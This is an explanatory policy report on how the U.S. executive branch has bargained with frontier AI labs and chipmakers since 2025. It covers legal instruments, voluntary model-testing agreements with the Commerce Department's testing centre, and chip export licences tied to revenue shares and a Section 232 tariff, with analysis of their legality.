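# Governing frontier AI by negotiation: how the U.S. executive branch has bargained with AI developers since 2025

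## How the U.S. government can bind an AI developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best ones available at the time. The companies that develop such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. No U.S. federal statute governs when or how a frontier lab may release a model. Since 2025, executive branch officials have instead settled many such questions with one company at a time, through contracts, export-control letters, requests and unpublished terms. *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) described a run of company-specific interventions outside formal rule-making, with little guidance on what the administration expects.

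Officials had other options. The federal government has five main ways to get a developer to do something, and some give many more people a say than others.

### The five instruments

| Instrument | Who must agree | What the public sees | Who can challenge it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | House, Senate and president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | The bill, the votes, the final text | Anyone it harms, in court, on constitutional grounds | Months to years |
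| Notice-and-comment rule | The agency, usually after White House review | The draft, the comments, the final rule and its reasons | Anyone it harms, in court; Congress, by a vote of disapproval | Often a year or more |
| Order to one company under an existing statute | The agency alone | Often nothing | The company, as far as the statute allows | Days |
| Contract | The agency and the company | Often the award and its value, seldom every term | The two parties; rival bidders, over the award | Weeks to months |
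| Request | The company | Nothing, unless one side talks | Hardly anyone | Hours to days |

An agency can write rules or issue orders only where Congress has given it the power by statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has been a very important statute for AI. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described how these controls work in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The president may regulate exports and must do so mainly through the Commerce Department, which keeps the list of controlled items, requires licences for them and pursues violations.

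U.S. agencies ordinarily make binding rules through notice-and-comment rule-making. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. A company can ask a court to strike down the rule, for example because the agency ignored a serious objection. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the agency must also send each new rule to both chambers of Congress before it takes effect, and for 60 days Congress can use special procedures to disapprove it.

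Export controls are an exception to much of this. Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that requires the comment round and provides the basis for the usual lawsuit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, can therefore put a rule into force first and take comments afterwards. It did so in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text on 16 November, the rule took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Because a general rule took effect three days after filing, speed is a weaker argument for dealing with companies one by one in this field than it may seem. Producing the text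 took much longer, however, since BIS had promised a new rule in May 2025.

An order to one company skips the draft and the comments. BIS can, for instance, use a non-public "is-informed" letter to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The Congressional Review Act also doesn't cover such an order, because it exempts "rules of particular applicability". GAO interprets these as rules that address an identified entity and what it may or may not do, in light of that entity's circumstances. Commerce therefore has to tell Congress if it makes a demand of every developer, but not if it makes the same demand of only one. The company can still sue, but because export controls are exempt from the ordinary review provisions, it has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

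The second of those arguments can have some force when officials apply an old statute to new technology. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), described BIS's long-standing position that no export occurs when a company hosts software on a U.S. server and lets foreigners use it remotely, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. Most people use a frontier model in roughly that way, through a website or an app, so how far export law reaches such a model is at least debatable.

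In a contract, the government acts as a customer, and its terms bind a company only if the company wants the business. Contract terms can still resemble a general rule. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, was considering standards for protecting government data that language models process. Axios reported that these would apply to any company that wants to sell to the government. A department that writes a similar clause into a single contract may get the same protection from that supplier without consulting the rest of the industry.

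A government request has no legal force, which makes it hard to challenge in court. Under the test that a federal appeals court applied in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), an agency action is final, and so open to ordinary review, only if it completes the agency's decision-making and also determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A company that agrees to a request therefore has little to challenge unless it can show that the request was backed by an unlawful threat. Companies still agree to such requests. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

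There are two explanations for why a company would agree, and both may be right. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that if the White House vets models before release, officials can block a lab's revenue and so extract concessions. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal analysis of the administration's AI policy, argues that the largest labs benefit from the arrangement, because a company with good access to the White House may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a comprehensive law. A smaller competitor without that access would not have the same incentive.

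The table omits executive orders because they are the president's instructions to agencies. An executive order puts no duty on a private company without a statute behind it. Just Security made this point about Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models before release. The order invokes no statute, and courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to make it a mandatory permit system. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), noted that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining.

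### Who holds the levers

A few federal bodies turn up again and again:

- The Commerce Department, through BIS, decides which exports need a licence and who gets one.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel anyone to hand one over.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the agencies.
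- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on technology and helps draft AI policy.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, has the final say on which models fall under the June 2026 order, on the basis of classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, controls military purchasing and can designate a supplier a supply chain risk, a finding that can shut the company out of defence work.

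The officials who negotiate with AI developers are not always the ones with formal power over them, so a developer may not be able to tell from the statute whom it needs to persuade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but Axios reported that Amazon contacted him in June 2026 with safety concerns about Anthropic's models. The same report described a clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Five months later, when BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access to chips, it said, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

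### Negotiation as a substitute for legislation

Officials often bargain with companies, and most of that bargaining does not replace any law. Negotiation substitutes for legislation when officials and one company agree on terms for a matter that a general rule could have settled. That rule could be a statute or an agency regulation, including a regulation that no agency can issue today, since Congress could grant the power.

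Governing by negotiation differs from ordinary purchasing, such as a department negotiating the price of chatbot subscriptions. It also differs from settling alleged violations of existing rules. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes a February 2026 settlement in which the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over allegations of unlicensed re-exports. The rules in that case already applied to everyone. Negotiated terms on who may use a new model before the public does count as governing by negotiation, because they aren't specific to one lab and a legislature could write them for all labs.

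Choosing between a general rule and a private agreement is hardest when only one company has a model with the worrying ability. Competitors tend to catch up, and a published rule would already apply to them, whereas the government would have to negotiate a new agreement with each one. Still, a letter to the one developer might do the same job for now with less paperwork, and the case for it is stronger where the evidence is classified or where a model can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Private negotiation also excludes everyone who isn't a party to it. In July 2026 the White House reportedly gave the frontier labs its draft standards under the June order and collected their feedback, which gave them something like a comment period that nobody else had. No draft was public by the end of that month, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*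 (2026).

Some members of Congress have objected on these grounds. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration "is deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model" (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). She objected that no law, process or oversight stood behind those decisions.

### How the gap opened

The Biden administration had started to build general requirements. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make that reporting routine, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed.

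President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. A later order from the same White House links the revocation to Executive Order 14179, of 23 January. But the president's notice to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), shows that he used Executive Order 14148 of 20 January, which lists the Biden order. Trump also told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or replace it where appropriate. A president can revoke a requirement imposed by executive order this quickly, even when the order relies on a statute.

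A second general measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. It also contained the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that it was ending the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it.

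The formal repeal took eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule, and Commerce replied that it had only begun a process. On 12 May 2026 GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final action. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, because the instruction was final, applied to every company, and suspended licensing duties that were still legally in effect. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster recorded. Until then, companies had to judge for themselves how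 much weight to give a regulation that was still in effect but that Commerce had said it would not enforce.

Congress spent much of 2025 arguing over whether states could enforce their own AI laws. Several states had passed such laws, and supporters of a moratorium on enforcing them put the measure into that summer's large tax and budget bill. Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) that Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority and that two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The bill then passed the Senate 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium, as Inside Privacy recounted in *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

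Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and says that none yet exists. Until one does, the Attorney General is to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, Commerce is to list the state laws it considers onerous, and states with laws on that list are to lose some federal broadband money. Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects. The order does not itself override any state law, as the law firm DWT (2025) pointed out, and its success depends on what existing statutes allow.

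Under one clause, agencies are to consider making certain grants conditional for states with AI laws the administration opposes. To get the money, those states would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the laws while they receive it. The administration thus proposed to bargain with individual states over a question that Congress had just declined to settle nationally.

Congress has not since passed a law governing frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in June 2025 that no law gave any agency broad authority over AI, and DWT found the same that December. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 2026 there was almost no chance of a law before the midterm elections, though a few senators were still trying. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting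 guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. The Congress elected in November is more interested in AI legislation, but Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will still have to survive a presidential veto.

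## Testing agreements between the labs and the Commerce Department

The mildest form of this bargaining involves no government order. Labs agree to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate their new models, usually before public release. CAISI took over the arrangement from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency.

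### Who has signed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding provided for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

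Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It doesn't name the earlier partners, but they were presumably OpenAI and Anthropic.

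Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the new agreements as a change of course by the White House, but there were signs of ambivalence. Axios noted that CAISI's previous director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, had reportedly lost the job after four days. Commerce also took the details of the agreements off its website within a week of the announcement. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the link led to an error page on 11 May and later to CAISI's site. The agreements seem to have survived, since press reports in June still counted all three companies as participants.

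### From safety research to national security

NIST has described the agreements twice, once for each round of signings.

| | 2024 announcement | 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research on safety risks and how to reduce them | Assessing capabilities that matter for national security, and the state of international competition |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release |
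| Versions with weaker safeguards | No mention | Developers frequently supply them |
| Testers | The institute | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies |
| Classified testing | No mention | Possible |
| Feedback to the lab | Possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK's institute | Voluntary product improvements; no mention of the UK |

The word "safety" does not appear in the 2026 text. Some of the change may be in emphasis, however, because both documents are summaries and the first may have left out practices that already existed. For example, testing with other agencies started before the renaming. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group the old institute set up with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National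 Institutes of Health.

### How a test runs

NIST's 2026 description and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, which covers the predecessor of the GPT-5.6 models, make the sequence reasonably clear. A system card is the safety report a lab publishes with a new model.

The lab first gives CAISI a version of the model close to the one it plans to release, and often a second version with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so testers need the second version to measure what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed.

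CAISI's staff then run the tests, joined by colleagues from other agencies when the subject requires it. Some tests can run on classified systems, which presumably lets testers compare a model's answers with information that the lab's staff may not see. The agencies' evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS group. The lab gets at least a summary of the results, since OpenAI published one, and decides for itself what to change. CAISI can test the model again after its public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

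It is unclear how long CAISI gets to test a model. OpenAI gave no dates for CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested pre-release versions of the model for biological risks, worked from 2 to 9 April, so an outside tester may have only about a week.

CAISI cannot hold up a release on its own authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to its staff. A lab might have promised in its agreement to wait for results, which outsiders can't rule out without seeing the text, but such a promise would be hard to enforce because the agreement has no legal force. A worrying result could still lead the lab, or officials who do have legal powers, to delay a launch. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group made the judgment that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards were sufficient.

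### What the tests of GPT-5.5 found

OpenAI gave CAISI two versions of GPT-5.5 before launch, one representative of the release and one that refused fewer requests. CAISI tested both for biological and cyber capabilities.

In the biology test, CAISI and other government partners used hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security to assess whether the model could give technical help to biology experts. The testing did not indicate a broad increase in such capabilities over a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual training to refuse. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give scores or the number of scenarios, and the result does not rule out an increase in some narrow area.

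CAISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities with automated benchmarks and hands-on work by experts. The model beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and on a benchmark for discovering software vulnerabilities. The experts tested it on finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets, and switched to the less restricted version whenever the launch version refused. They found it marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

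CAISI's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also tested GPT-5.5 before launch with similar access, and OpenAI published the results. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. With margins of error of about 13 and 20 percentage points, the two ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that this would take an expert 20 hours, and neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had managed it. The institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a foothold, but noted that the simulation left out many defences that real networks have. The model failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

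One success in ten is weak evidence, but a reader who knew only of CAISI's "marginal increase" would probably not have expected it. The two bodies may have measured different things. CAISI's experts worked alongside the model, whereas in the British simulation it worked alone with a large computing budget. Irregular, a private security lab, also found a clear improvement in long attack scenarios, with GPT-5.5 succeeding in 26% of attempts on average and GPT-5.4 in 9%. Outsiders can dispute these numbers because OpenAI published them, but CAISI's numbers were left out, and it isn't public whether OpenAI or CAISI made that choice.

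According to Transformer, later system cards, including OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some findings only in classified form. It also has far fewer resources. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

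### What each side gains

The agreements let the government see what the best models can do before foreign governments and criminals can use them. It could hardly learn this any other way, because only the labs can supply unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

The main benefit to a lab is expertise that it can't easily hire, particularly on threats where the relevant knowledge is classified. A lab can also point to government testing when customers or legislators ask whether a model is safe. OpenAI apparently values the arrangement, since it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. It may also have made that request because it would rather have a well-funded tester with no regulatory powers than a regulator.

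Lutnick had also designated CAISI as industry's primary contact within the government for testing commercial AI systems. But when officials restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's in mid-2026, Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved, even though its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. Both companies had been giving the government early access since 2024, but cooperating with the testers did not protect them from harsher measures by other officials.

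### When a lab declines

Meta is the best-documented holdout among the labs. On 23 June 2026, Reuters, citing The New York Times, reported that the administration was pressing the company in confidential emails to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta had launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, in April and was the only major U.S. developer without an agreement. According to Quartz (2026), Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company shared the administration's goals and expected to reach an agreement.

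Meta apparently suffered no penalty. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) described the episode as "one of pressure rather than penalty" and suggested that Meta had commercial reasons to keep its newest designs to itself. But the article also noted that the government had restricted Anthropic's models that same month, so a request for voluntary review could look like the milder part of a more coercive policy. Nobody has shown that officials linked the two in their emails to Meta, though Meta's managers could have made the connection from news reports.

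In August, Meta attended a White House meeting where the companies accepted a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported. In September, it was one of six companies to sign a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Neither commitment is a testing agreement with CAISI, but together they suggest that a large lab finds it hard to stay outside every voluntary arrangement for long.

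### What the public cannot see

CAISI published some of its findings itself until June 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials then told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June executive order. The order invites developers to give the government models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report.

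Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June asking them to let CAISI publish again. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also cited CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, work that businesses could use to avoid unsafe products. He supported a larger role for the NSA in testing and saw no conflict between that and publication.

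The pause was still in force in November, five months later. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had resigned after three months, and NIST's director was filling in, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let political staff soften or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

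There is a decent case for keeping some test results secret, since a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers too. The same argument is much weaker for the agreements themselves. NIST's two announcements summarise them without reproducing the text, and leave out several terms that a developer or a legislator would want to know:

- how long before release the lab must hand over a model, and which models count;
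- whether the lab can refuse a particular test, or launch before the results are in;
- who may publish the results, and whether the lab can edit or veto what CAISI writes;
- which agencies may see the findings, and whether they may use them against the lab, for example in an export-control decision;
- how either side can end the agreement;
- what CAISI changed when it renegotiated the earlier partnerships.

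It is unclear whether all five labs accepted the same terms. A sixth developer deciding whether to sign would have to rely on what CAISI told it about the other labs' terms, or ask those competitors.

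## Chip export licences in return for a share of revenue

Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) design chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. Neither is a frontier lab, and their dealings with the government did not concern model releases. Their case is relevant because it was an early and unusually open trade, in which officials eased export restrictions on certain chips and the companies agreed to give up a share of their revenue. The officials also had the power to stop a sale, whereas CAISI's testers can only ask labs to cooperate.

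### The licence requirement of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip with reduced performance, for China to comply with earlier export limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of these. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, which TipRanks quoted, officials were concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department confirmed that AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips needed licences too, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

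The licence requirement was expensive for Nvidia. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement took effect and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. By the summer, officials could offer Nvidia licences worth billions of dollars without asking Congress or publishing a rule.

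### Fifteen percent of revenue

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in early August. The government granted the H20 licences two days later and approved AMD's exports at the same time, according to a Financial Times report that TrendForce (2025) summarised. On 11 August Trump confirmed that both companies would give the government 15% of their revenue from the chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue*, 2025).

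Fortune (2025) argued that the deal turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". A payment to the U.S. government doesn't make a chip less useful in a Chinese supercomputer, so taking 15% of the revenue did not reduce the risk that officials had described in April. If that risk was not serious, the companies should not have needed to pay. The best reply is probably that the risk was moderate and officials were weighing it against economic benefits, including keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That could justify granting the licences, but it doesn't explain the payment.

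Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors on 27 August that the government had not yet published a regulation codifying the 15% requirement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that month that a government request for a share of revenue could expose the company to litigation.

Sales were also small. Nvidia reported in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, that it earned about $60 million from the H20 under the August licences in its financial year to 25 January 2026. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. At 15%, the government's share would have been about $9 million from Nvidia and $58 million from AMD. Neither company seems to have published how much it paid, if anything.

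### A rule and a tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a second deal, covering more powerful chips. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, if they paid the government a 25% fee. This time officials wrote the arrangement into general measures, two of which took effect on 15 January 2026.

One was a licensing rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before the rule, BIS presumed it would deny applications to export such chips to China. It now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to U.S. customers, exports may not delay U.S. orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The conditions BIS lists in its explanation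 of the rule do not include a payment. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, as export-control law allows.

The money comes from the other measure, a presidential proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation imposes a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

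An import tariff seems a strange way to charge for sales to China, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The two measures work together as follows:

1. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to ship the same chip to China from another country.
2. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
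3. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where the importer owes 25% of their value.
4. An importer can often reclaim most of a duty when it re-exports the goods, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation does not allow drawback on this tariff, as EY noted in *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

Nvidia gave the same account in its annual report, saying that its H200 licence requires a U.S. inspection and that the chips will "as a result" incur the tariff.

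| | Arrangement of August 2025 | Measures of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | H20 and MI308 | H200, MI325X and similar chips |
| Companies | Nvidia and AMD | Any company that trades in such chips |
| Charge | 15% of revenue from sales to China | 25% of the value of the imported chips |
| Published text | None | A BIS rule and a presidential proclamation |
| Statutes invoked | None publicly | Export Control Reform Act; Trade Expansion Act |

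### What Nvidia sold, and what the government could collect

In February 2026 the U.S. government licensed Nvidia to export small quantities of H200 chips to specific customers. On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August the Chinese government had issued import licences for deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's U.S. allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

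Sales then rose, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said that the shipments had stopped and that Nvidia's forecast included no more. Kress gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on U.S. technology, and Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

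That quarter's sales can serve to compare the two rates:

- A 15% share of $2.4 billion is $360 million.
- A 25% share of $2.4 billion is $600 million, or $240 million more.

The difference may be smaller, because the companies agreed to share revenue, while a tariff is based on the value of the goods when they enter the country. If Nvidia's importing subsidiary bought the chips from another part of the company for 60% of the final sale price, and customs accepted that value, the tariff would be 25% of $1.44 billion. That is $360 million, the same amount as the revenue share.

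The tariff could also have raised much more than $600 million. If the chips in Hong Kong took the licensed route, the importer already owed duty on them, whereas a share of revenue would be due only after a sale. Most of those chips are probably not counted in the $2.4 billion, because 600,000 chips would then average only $4,000 each, far below the usual price of an H200. The tariff receipts do not appear to be public.

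### The legal objections

News organisations questioned the legality of the August 2025 arrangement as soon as Trump confirmed it. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called it "legally questionable", and the headline of an Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), called it potentially unconstitutional.

One legal objection to the revenue share relies on the Constitution's Export Clause, which states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for services, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect, because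 it grows with every sale even though a licence for a large order may cost the government no more to process than a licence for a small one.

The administration gave only a brief answer. Officials described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Wealth Professional's *Trump secures 15% revenue share from Nvidia, AMD*, and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality. The argument seems to be that the payment is not a tax because Nvidia and AMD chose to make it. This is weak, because any exporter can avoid an export tax by not exporting. The government had also imposed the licence requirement only four months earlier.

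The government has a better defence in the Export Clause's words "from any State". An H20 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China is never exported from a U.S. state, so the clause may not protect it. This defence would not cover chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

The other objection to the H20 arrangement, probably the stronger one, rests on the Export Control Reform Act. The Act forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application, and it makes no exception for chips that ship from Taiwan. The government could argue that the 15% became due only on later sales, after officials had finished considering the application. But if officials granted the licences because the companies had promised to pay, it's hard to see the payment as separate from that consideration.

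The January 2026 measures are easier to defend. BIS charges nothing for the licence, and the Constitution lets Congress tax imports. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allowed the president to impose licence fees on imported oil, so the statute permits some monetary charges.

A challenger could reply that this is effectively an export tax. The tariff exempts chips that stay in the country to build up the U.S. technology industry, and the ban on drawback stops exporters from recovering the duty. It is also odd to treat these imports as a national security threat when BIS's own rule requires companies to bring the chips in. A court might still accept the tariff, since it is formally a duty on imports and judges usually give the president considerable latitude on national security.

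### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling could remedy. A company that had paid the 15% would have the clearest injury. Its consent might not prevent a suit, since a company can sometimes pay a charge and then sue for a refund, as the exporter in the *U.S. Shoe* case did. But the government would argue that Nvidia and AMD had accepted the charge as part of a bargain. Both companies also depended on the same officials for their next licences, and might have lost access to the Chinese market even if they won a refund.

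Other potential plaintiffs would have had more difficulty:

- A rival chipmaker could claim that the deal put it at a disadvantage. It would need a comparable chip and a real prospect of selling it in China, and if it could already export without paying, the deal helped it.
- A Chinese customer could claim that it paid a higher price, but it would have to show that the payment to the government caused the increase.
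- A shareholder would usually have to sue on the company's behalf, because the company is the one that loses the money.
- A member of Congress or a citizen who thinks the exports endanger national security has an objection that millions of people share, which courts rarely accept as an injury.

The arrangement may therefore have been unlawful with no one both able and willing to challenge it. A challenge to the tariff is somewhat more likely, because any importer that pays it can contest it in the Court of International Trade, including a company that never negotiated with the White House. But the tariff covers so few chips that few importers may pay it.

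### From a private bargain to a general rule

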